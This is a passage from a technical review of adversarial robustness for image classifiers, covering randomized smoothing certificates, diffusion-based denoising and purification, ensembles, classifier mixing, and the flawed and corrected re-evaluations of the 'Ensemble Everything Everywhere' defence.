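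Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their central objection is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. A classifier that always returns the same label gets a certificate for every input but is useless. They conclude that a certificate by itself gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

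A defender mainly needs to know whether an attack changed the classifier's answer. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe how a certificate helps with that. The system certifies the image it receives and abstains if the certified radius is below r. If it does not abstain and the attacker moved the original image by at most r, the original lies within the certified ball and gets the same label. The attack therefore did not change the answer, although the classifier may have been wrong about the original too. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker known to stay within r. The dispute is over whether actual attackers do, and the Shadow Attack shows that they need not if their only aim is to avoid notice.

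This use requires a certificate for every incoming image, which took about 2,000 passes through the network in Zargarbashi and colleagues' tests. They propose a substitute that needs one pass, plus 50 to choose the label. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. But it guarantees only that, averaged over future inputs, at most 5% are approved with a changed label. An attacker who can choose which image to alter could therefore succeed more often.

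Cullen and colleagues also object that certificates can help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certified radii to avoid searching where no adversarial example can exist. The attack found smaller perturbations than comparable attacks 74% more often and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. The certificates remain valid, since every successful perturbation must fall outside the certified ball. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping the radii secret. This could slow down an attacker who sees only the system's outputs, but a white-box attacker can compute the radii from the model.

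Finally, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions, turning certification into "security theater". They consider the objection that partial protection is still better than none, and reply that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. Whether it does depends on how people behave, and the user studies they cite concern differential privacy, not certified classifiers. Their technical point about norms is easier to check, since ℓ2 certificates for ImageNet fall far short of the usual ℓ∞ budget, and users can't learn this from the word "certified" alone.

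## Larger certificates from adversarial training, pre-trained models and ensembles, 2019 to 2026

A defender can apply smoothing to any base classifier. For a given σ, Cohen's certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) depends only on p_A, the probability that the base classifier returns its most common label for a noisy copy of the input. Adversarial training, pre-training and ensembling can all raise this probability, and stronger attacks cannot undo the resulting gain in certified accuracy.

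### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, ran adversarial training against the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so they attacked the average class probabilities. Let F(z)_y be the probability that the base network gives to the correct label y for an image z. The attack looks for an image x' within the ℓ2 budget that maximises

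$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F(x'+\eta)_y\big]$$

Expectation over transformation would instead maximise the average of −log F(x' + η)_y. Suppose the network misclassifies one of ten noisy copies, giving the correct label a probability of 0.01. Lowering this to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 0.46 but lowers the average probability by only 0.001, and the vote stays the same. The gradient of Salman's objective weights each copy's loss gradient in proportion to F(x' + η)_y, so the attack concentrates on copies that the network still classifies correctly. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximising the average loss and found it ineffective.

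The attack estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies. With one copy, it was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network, and it grew stronger with more copies, up to about 128. Training used at most eight copies to save computation. After each attack, the network trained on the adversarial image with the same noise samples added.

This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results as percentages.

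| Training of the base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| Adversarial | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| Adversarial, with pre-training | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| Adversarial, with both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

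The pre-training followed Hendrycks and colleagues, and the unlabelled images came from Carmon and colleagues. Adding either one gained seven points at the smallest radius, four or five at 0.5, and almost nothing at 1.0 or above. Using both was no better than using one, so they probably supply much the same information.

Each figure for adversarial training comes from the network that did best at that radius, out of a grid of several hundred possible settings, so no single network achieves every figure in the row. Training with larger perturbations raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered it at small ones.

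The new networks are more robust than Cohen's, not just easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy that Cohen's networks kept under Salman's attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably smaller certificates, because it prepares the network for attacks on single images rather than on the vote.

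Salman and colleagues also converted their ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 they certified 68.2% of images at a radius of 2/255, at least 3.9 percentage points more than earlier work. That radius is only a quarter of the usual 8/255.

### Removing the noise with a pre-trained diffusion model

All these base classifiers need special training on noisy images. Hadi Salman and colleagues avoided this in 2020 with denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier:

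$$f(x+\eta) = f_{\mathrm{clf}}\big(\mathrm{denoise}(x+\eta)\big)$$

Cohen's theorem accepts any base classifier, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier together, and a poor denoiser only lowers p_A. The team trained the denoiser either to reproduce the clean image or to preserve the classifier's answer on it, and preserving the answer worked better. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 33%, far below the 49% from training the classifier on noisy images.

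Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Such a model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. In training, it receives images of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

and learns to predict the noise, where α_t falls towards zero as the step number t increases. A smoothed classifier adds noise without shrinking the image. Multiplying x + η by √α_t gives the image the right scale and the noise a variance of α_tσ². Setting this equal to 1 − α_t gives the matching step:

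$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

For σ = 0.25, rescaling the pixel values to the diffusion model's range of −1 to 1 doubles the noise's standard deviation to 0.5. The matching diffusion step is the one with α_t = 0.8. The defence runs the diffusion model once at this step and passes the model's estimate of the clean image to the classifier.

Running all the remaining steps would produce a sharper image but a worse defence. Each step adds fresh noise and destroys some information about the original, so the model generates details that may belong to another class. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that additional steps increase the variance and lower ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids the problem. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion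 model 35 times for each copy.

Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, using one denoising step and no further training. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8%. The best earlier certified accuracy at that radius was 57%, and Kyungmin Lee had reached 41% in 2021 with an older diffusion model.

The 14-point gain reflects several changes at once. The classifier was a 305-million-parameter network with 88.6% ordinary accuracy, trained with extra data, while the earlier smoothing work of Cohen and Salman used a ResNet-50. Tests on CIFAR-10 separate their effects better. The next table gives certified accuracy in percent. Every row uses the same diffusion model, trained only on CIFAR-10.

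| Classifier after the denoiser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 only | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| The same, tuned on denoised images | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Pre-trained on a larger dataset | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| The same, tuned on denoised images | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Pre-training the classifier helped a lot when the classifier was not tuned for denoised images. With tuning, pre-training added less than three points at the two smaller radii and nothing at the larger ones. Much of its benefit therefore came from making the classifier more robust to the denoiser's errors, which a short tuning phase can also do without outside data.

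The range of noise used to train the diffusion model also affects accuracy. Carlini and colleagues trained several models on different ranges and tested them at σ = 0.5. Accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images was 60.1% with a model trained only at that noise level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the standard full range. Training at other noise levels evidently improves a denoiser at the level the defence uses, which helps explain why a general-purpose model outperformed the custom denoisers.

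The method needs no new training, but certification takes a lot of computation because each noisy copy has to pass through two large networks. At the reported speed of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on a data-centre graphics card, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

It also works less well with heavy noise, where the denoiser is more likely to produce features of the wrong class. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. To improve results at larger radii, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, combined a diffusion model with classifiers already trained for smoothing and added a second, local round of smoothing after denoising. They reported a certified accuracy of 53.0% at a radius of 1.5 and gave 36.0% as the previous best. However, Carlini and colleagues had listed 39.8%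 for an ensemble at that radius, so the improvement was probably nearer 13 points than 17.

### Averaging several networks under noise

An ensemble can raise p_A because its members do not all react to the noise in the same way. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, averaged the class scores of k networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. Consider the margin on a noisy copy, meaning the score of the leading label minus that of its closest rival. Suppose that each member's margin has variance s² over the noise and that any two members' margins have correlation ζ. The variance of the average adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

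$$\frac{k s^2 + k(k-1)\zeta s^2}{k^2} = s^2\,\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

With ten members and ζ = 0.5, the variance falls to 0.55 of its original value. More members cannot reduce it below ζ.

A simplified case shows the effect on the radius. If only two labels compete and the margin follows a normal distribution with mean μ, then

$$p_A = \Phi\Big(\frac{\mu}{s}\Big), \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = \frac{\sigma\mu}{s}$$

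Averaging similar networks barely changes μ but reduces s. A variance ratio of 0.55 therefore multiplies the radius by 1/√0.55, or 1.35. With σ = 0.5, this raises p_A from 0.9 to 0.958 and the radius from 0.64 to 0.86. Even an infinite ensemble would multiply the radius by only 1.41 at this correlation. With k uncorrelated members, the factor would be √k, as it is for linear classifiers with perpendicular gradients.

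The certificate does not depend on the normal distribution, because the procedure bounds p_A by sampling the actual ensemble. In the model, averaging is harmful when the mean margin is negative, because less variance then makes the ensemble more consistently wrong.

In the experiments, the average certified radius of ensembles of three to ten networks was 5% to 21% larger than their best member's, with wrongly classified images counted as having radius zero. The ensembles' certified accuracy was only slightly higher than that of the best single networks. In the results that Carlini and colleagues collected, the ensembles certified 57.0% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 56.0% for Salman's single network. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the figures were 60.4% and 57.6%.

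Every member of an ensemble must classify every noisy copy, so ten networks take ten times the computation of one. Horváth and colleagues reduced this in two ways. The first, which a single network can also use, samples in stages for a radius chosen in advance, and it cut computation by a factor of up to 55. The second applies only to ensembles. A few members classify each copy first, and the rest run only if those disagree. An ensemble that follows this rule is still a fixed base classifier, so the certificate still applies.

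The extra computation can be worthwhile. ETH SRI, the Zurich laboratory that developed the method, reports that three small ResNet-20 networks outperformed one ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with much less computation. Giving a single network more noisy copies of each input barely increased its certified radius, except near the maximum that the number of samples allows. More samples only make the estimate of p_A more precise, whereas averaging networks changes p_A itself.

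DRT, a method from Zhuolin Yang and colleagues, trains ensemble members to have diverse gradients and large margins. On ImageNet its certified accuracy was only 46.8% at radius 0.5, but it was the highest in Carlini's comparison at radii 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. At those three radii it led Horváth's ensembles by about two percentage points or less, which is weak evidence that training for diversity works better than changing only the random seed.

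### Certified ensembles without noise

Some certificates need no random sampling. For small networks, a program can calculate a region that contains every output an attacker could cause within the budget, then check that the correct label has the highest score throughout that region. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) extended such methods to ensembles that average their members' scores, take a majority vote, or answer only when all members agree.

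An averaging ensemble is the simplest to certify because one added linear layer turns its members into a single network. A certificate for the average also guarantees that a unanimous ensemble won't return a wrong label, though it may still reject the altered image. To make the unanimous ensemble return a wrong label, an attacker must make every member score that label above the correct one, which would also make its average score higher. Certifying the members separately works fairly well for unanimity, where one robust member is enough, but is almost useless for a majority vote among many members, because more than half must be robust on the same image.

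Jonas and Evans trained the members of an ensemble to resist different mistakes. One network protected only images of even digits and was certifiably robust on 77.5% of those, but on 38.0% of all MNIST images. An average of two such specialists was certifiably robust on 78.1% of test images and an average of ten on 85.6%, compared with 72.7% for one network trained to resist every mistake. Unlike the specialists that He and colleagues defeated in 2017, these members were trained to be robust, and the guarantee covers attacks on all of them at once. The evidence comes only from handwritten digits.

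### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly improved the diffusion approach. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the denoiser's error. If ε is the true noise, scaled to variance one, and ε̂ is the model's estimate, the classifier receives

$$x + \sigma(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)$$

The error therefore grows with σ even if the noise estimate is equally accurate. Carlini and colleagues had tuned classifiers on random examples of such errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues train on worse errors, which they find by taking a gradient step on the noise to increase the classifier's loss and then denoising the result. In their own runs on ImageNet, this certified 74% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 68% for tuning on random errors and 62% for no tuning. But they tested only 100 images,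 so the sampling error on the 74% is about nine points either way.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each image. This can invalidate the guarantee from Cohen's theorem, because an attacker might change which σ is chosen. They therefore use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to choose the label. If the choice of σ is certified within R₁, and the label for that σ is certified within R₂, then both hold within the smaller of R₁ and R₂. The two failure probabilities add up.

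The adaptive system is meant to do well at both small and large radii, using about 60% more computation, but it only partly succeeds. On ImageNet, it certified 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5. Diffusion denoising with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at all three, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. The adaptive system was ahead only at 2.0, where it certified 17.0% and the fixed system certified nothing. The gains that Sun and colleagues emphasise are over an earlier adaptive method.

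Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine random noise inside the network with layers that limit how fast the output can change. They report 55.6% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and claim to surpass leading certified defences, but they leave diffusion denoisers out of their comparison. They also list Cohen's ImageNet results at half their actual radii, so the 49% at radius 0.5 appears under 0.25.

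The guarantee is questionable. Dhar and colleagues argue that each block of the network can at most double the distance between two inputs, and that a stack of blocks has the same limit. The second claim does not follow from the first, since two blocks that each double a distance can together multiply it by four. A certificate that assumes a factor of two for the whole network could therefore be too large.

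Lin and colleagues report much higher numbers for Laplace-bridged smoothing on CIFAR-10, including 86.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5. The ℓ1 norm sums the absolute changes to all pixel values, so this radius permits far fewer changes than the same radius in ℓ2. The method certifies an approximation of the network, so these certificates are as doubtful as its ℓ2 ones.

The table therefore includes only results for ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, in per cent.

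| Method | Year | Certified | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise | 2019 | 49 | 67 |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 2019 | 56 | 65 |
| Custom denoiser | 2020 | 33 | 60 |
| Smoothed ensemble | 2021 | 57 | 66 |
| Diffusion denoiser, no tuning | 2022 | 71 | 83 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ chosen per image | 2025 | 61 | 74 |
| Diffusion denoiser, adversarial tuning | 2025 | 74 | 79 |
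| Rate-limited network with internal noise | 2026 | 56 | 72 |

The 74% is the highest of these figures, but with 100 test images it is statistically indistinguishable from the 71% of 2022. The classifier that achieved it had 87 million parameters, compared with 305 million in 2022, so adversarial tuning may have made up for the smaller network. Testing both classifiers on the same thousand images would show whether the tuning adds anything to the larger one.

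## Combinations without a guarantee, 2022 to 2026

A diffusion denoiser provides a certificate only if the classifier then votes on many noisy copies of the image. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, cleans and classifies a single copy. It therefore has no certificate, and the case for its robustness depends on how well it withstands attacks. The same is true of two later designs, one that mixes an accurate classifier with a robust one and another that combines pre-training, random noise and an ensemble in a single network.

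### Diffusion purification

DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise to the possibly attacked image. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the noise's standard deviation is equivalent to about 0.17 on pixel values between 0 and 1. A public diffusion model then removes the noise in about a hundred small steps, most of which add a little fresh noise. Certified denoising uses only one step. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Neither network needs adversarial training.

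The noise should mask the adversarial change while leaving the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean images closer together. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original, but this bound is lowest when the defence adds no noise. The theory therefore doesn't show that purification undoes an attack on any particular image.

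In practice, the purified image ends up further from the original than the attacked image was. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured an average ℓ2 distance from the clean CIFAR-10 image of 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purifiers rarely restore the clean input.

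In the original tests, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 40.93% with a ResNet-50, three points more than the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison. It also seemed to resist kinds of attack that other networks had not been trained against. Under an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values, it kept 55.0%, while a network trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples kept 4.8%.

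All these figures depend on the attacker's gradients. An attack on the whole defence has to differentiate through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than a graphics card normally has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

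Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced this with a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They ran 200 PGD steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). Later teams computed the full gradient by checkpointing, which saves only the intermediate images and recomputes each step when needed.

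The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as the attacks improved.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA with EOT | Treated as the identity | 81.40 |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with EOT | Adjoint method | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Surrogate | 46.84 |
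| *ADBM* (2024) | PGD with EOT | Full, by checkpointing | 45.83 |
| Du, Hill and Cai (2026) | PGD with EOT | Full, by checkpointing | 41.76 |

BPDA did worst because the identity is a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that such a purifier substantially changes even clean images.

AutoAttack also overstates the robustness of this defence. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure and a leading adversarially trained network of the same size had almost the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 63.60% and 63.38%. PGD with averaged gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, but the adversarially trained network still reached 66.01%. Under the stronger attack for each model, the adversarially trained network leads by more than 16 points.

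In the original paper, Nie and colleagues found that removing the fresh noise from the denoising steps cut accuracy under attack from 70.64% to 39.86%, and they concluded that randomness made the defence more robust. Under an attack that used full gradients, *ADBM* measured 45.83% for random denoising and 41.21% for a similar deterministic version. Most of the apparent benefit of the fresh noise therefore came from its effect on the attack.

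*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, by Du and colleagues, also corrected an error in the other direction. Because purification is random, an attack that stops at the first wrong answer may have succeeded only by luck. Du and colleagues therefore saved the attacked images and classified each one again with 50 fresh purifications. *DiffAttack* (2023) had reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but when they ran its attack and checked the results this way, accuracy was 61.57%. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 41.76% under the same check, with a sampling error of about four points either way on 510 images.

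On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's 20-step attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy only to 38.71%. Du and colleagues measured 22% using 50 steps and full gradients. They tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about eight points either way, but even the top of that range is well below the original 40.93%.

The defence held up much better in ℓ2. At the standard budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58% robust accuracy, and Du and colleagues still measured 77.65%. The best adversarially trained networks of the same size had a similar accuracy under AutoAttack, about 79%.

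### What purification contributes

Liu and Wei separate the remaining robustness into two parts, one of which comes from compression. If the noise draws stay fixed, the purifier maps a neighbourhood of images with an ℓ2 radius of about 1.00 to one with a radius of 0.24, and adversarial changes shrink with it. They found that purifiers that compress more give larger gains in robustness when the randomness is fixed.

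The other part comes from the attacker not knowing the draws. Different draws push the same image in different directions, so a change that works well on average may be far from the best one for any single draw. Liu and Wei cite a test by Yiming Liu and colleagues in which accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the draws. They regard the difference as gradient masking that averaging cannot remove.

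Whether that is a fair description depends on the threat model. Under the usual white-box convention, the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the individual draws, so the 42% to 47% from averaged gradients applies. The 16.8% applies if the draws leak or the defender reuses them. More than half of DiffPure's remaining ℓ∞ robustness therefore seems to depend on keeping the draws secret.

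Several methods meant to strengthen purification helped little or did harm. Lee and Kim found that averaging many purifications raised ordinary accuracy by up to eight points but left robust accuracy unchanged. Nie and colleagues had reported that purification also improved adversarially trained classifiers, but it lowered one such classifier's accuracy under the stronger attack from 69.03% to 58.24%. This is probably because the classifier had learned to resist small changes to real images, while the purifier gives it partly regenerated ones.

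A variant called GDMP guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input. This improves accuracy on unaltered inputs, but it can also preserve an attacker's changes. Under Lee and Kim's attack, GDMP's accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance based on squared pixel differences, and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity.

The diffusion model's training data also matter. Du and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% when the same kind of diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.89% when it was trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A public diffusion model is therefore useful only if it was trained on images like those it has to clean.

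Lee and Kim proposed an improvement that purifies the image eight times, adding little noise at first and more later. Its accuracy under attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10, nine points higher than DiffPure's but still well below that of adversarial training. On ImageNet it was 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested. That lead is doubtful because they attacked their method with the surrogate, and attacks using full gradients later lowered DiffPure's ImageNet score sharply.

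New purifiers have continued to appear, but their tests vary widely in strength. *MANI-Pure* (2025) tests its defence with ten PGD steps and ten noise samples, alongside AutoAttack. *TARO* (2026) uses 20 steps and approximates the gradient through the purifier with a single step. Both attacks are far shorter than Lee and Kim's, and short attacks had already made the ADP ensemble look robust in 2019. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps, 20 noise samples and exact gradients, which is a much better test. However, it uses AutoAttack for its comparison with adversarial training, while acknowledging that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences.

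### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

Purification keeps an accurate classifier and tries to protect it. Yatong Bai and colleagues instead ran such a classifier alongside an adversarially trained one. Let p_acc and p_rob be the class probabilities from the accurate and the robust classifier. The mixture returns the most probable class under

$$p_{\mathrm{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\mathrm{acc}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)$$

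with α at least one half. In adaptive smoothing, which they proposed in 2023, a further small network chooses α for each input and is meant to rely more on the robust classifier when the image looks attacked.

Suppose an attacker has complete control over the accurate classifier and makes it put all its probability on one wrong label. Let m be the robust classifier's margin, the probability it gives the correct label minus that of its strongest rival. The mixture is still right if

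$$\alpha m > 1-\alpha, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For α = 0.6, the margin must exceed 0.67. If the robust classifier under attack assigns 0.90 to the correct label and 0.05 to its rival, the mixture assigns them 0.54 and 0.43 and is right. If the robust classifier assigns them 0.60 and 0.20, the mixture assigns them 0.36 and 0.52, and the attack succeeds even though the robust classifier alone would have been right.

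On an unaltered image, the accurate classifier can correct the robust one's mistakes. Suppose the robust classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 and the correct label, "dog", 0.35, while the accurate classifier gives "dog" 0.95. The mixture gives "dog" 0.59. This works because robust classifiers tend to be less confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones, even when the correct answers are for attacked images.

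The accurate classifier can rarely help against an attack. When an attacker can fool the robust classifier, the mixture is right only if the accurate one resists the same change, and an undefended network seldom does. The robust classifier's robust accuracy is therefore close to the highest the mixture can reach. The mixture improves accuracy on unattacked images, but the defender has to run two networks, and the mixture gets attacked images wrong when the robust classifier is right by too small a margin.

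MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, reduces that loss without further training. Before mixing, it transforms the robust classifier's scores to widen the gap between more and less confident predictions. Bai and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-100 this raised ordinary accuracy by 7.86 points over the robust classifier alone and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. Adaptive smoothing had reached 85.21% ordinary accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack.

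These claims are more plausible than most claims for ensembles because the robustness comes from adversarial training. They are also easier to check, because an evaluator can attack the robust classifier alone and count the images on which its margin stays above the threshold. For a fixed α, strange gradients in the accurate classifier cannot inflate that count. Adaptive smoothing is harder to test because the attacker may also fool the network that sets α.

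### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) claimed high robustness without adversarial training. They started from a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet and replaced each CIFAR input image with a stack of four versions, with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, all enlarged to the same size. They added random noise to each version, shifted it slightly in a random direction, and randomly changed its contrast and colour. The network learned to classify the whole stack at once.

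The second part is an ensemble within the network, in which a linear classifier on each intermediate layer makes its own prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on the final layer hardly affected the predictions of early and middle layers. When they altered an image of a car so that the final layer classified it as a tortoise, most layers still classified it as a car. Attacks on early or middle layers likewise tended not to fool the others. They expected that an attacker would have to fool many layers consistently, which should require a visible change to the image.

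However, these results concern transfer. An attacker can optimise against all the parts at once, as He and colleagues did in 2017 to defeat combined detectors.

The third part, CrossMax, combines the layers' predictions so that no single layer can dominate. Suppose three layers score an attacked picture of a cat, and the attacker has concentrated on the third layer.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
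| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.7 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

A plain average returns "dog". CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from its row, then subtracts the highest resulting value in each column from that column, and takes the median of each column.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | −12 | 0 | −11 |
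| Median | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The answer is now "cat". For the layers of a single network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest value instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate.

CrossMax also makes the defence hard to attack with gradients. In the example, the final score for "dog" depends on layer 2 and on the values subtracted from it, so its gradient gives no information about how to change layer 1. As the attack proceeds, a different layer may supply the median, which changes the gradient abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan regarded these changes as a strength. They also found that ten ordinary networks kept 22% accuracy at 4/255 with both subtractions in the right order, but at most 4% with the order reversed or with one or both subtractions left out.

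The full system combines three such self-ensembles with CrossMax, without any averaging during training. Under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, its accuracy was 71.88% on 128 CIFAR-10 images and 48.16% on 512 CIFAR-100 images. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78.13% and 51.28%, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the leaderboard's best models. However, in the same results, the system without adversarial training had only 37.32% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the end of the attack sequence. The 48.16% figure apparently comes from classifying the attacked images again with fresh noise.

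### The re-evaluation and its own error

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset at 8/255. The results below are from the corrected version of February 2025 and show average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent. The rows from PGD to the changed loss add one step at a time.

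| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed with a plain mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second attack, based on Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax with a mean made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, at 21 points. The attacker computed adversarial examples on this simpler model and then used them on the real defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, those examples should have failed. The final figures come from 100 images, so their sampling error is about six or seven points either way, small compared with the drops of 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100.

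An existing test would have exposed the weak evaluation. In 2022, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed retraining a defended model's last layer so that every test input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack strong enough to evaluate the defence should find these examples, but the original attack found them only 60% of the time. Plots of the loss also showed signs of the problem, with many sharp spikes that mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the random draws.

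The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, had wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited the change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could grow to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. For the corrected PGD attack, they saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program.

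Fort also ran a correctly bounded adaptive attack on a stronger model, which used all 54 layers of the network, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This supports his claim that the defence has some robustness, but it is far below the published 48%. The best adversarially trained model on the leaderboard had kept 42.67% accuracy.

He also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, such as "road" for a house. This may happen with some very small images, but two examples and a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence of how often. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own perturbations looked like the wrong class and others did not.

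Fort and Lakshminarayanan had hypothesised that a model is robust if attacks on it produce changes people can interpret. The re-evaluated model is a counterexample, since its gradients resemble the target classes but its robustness is low. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had the same combination.

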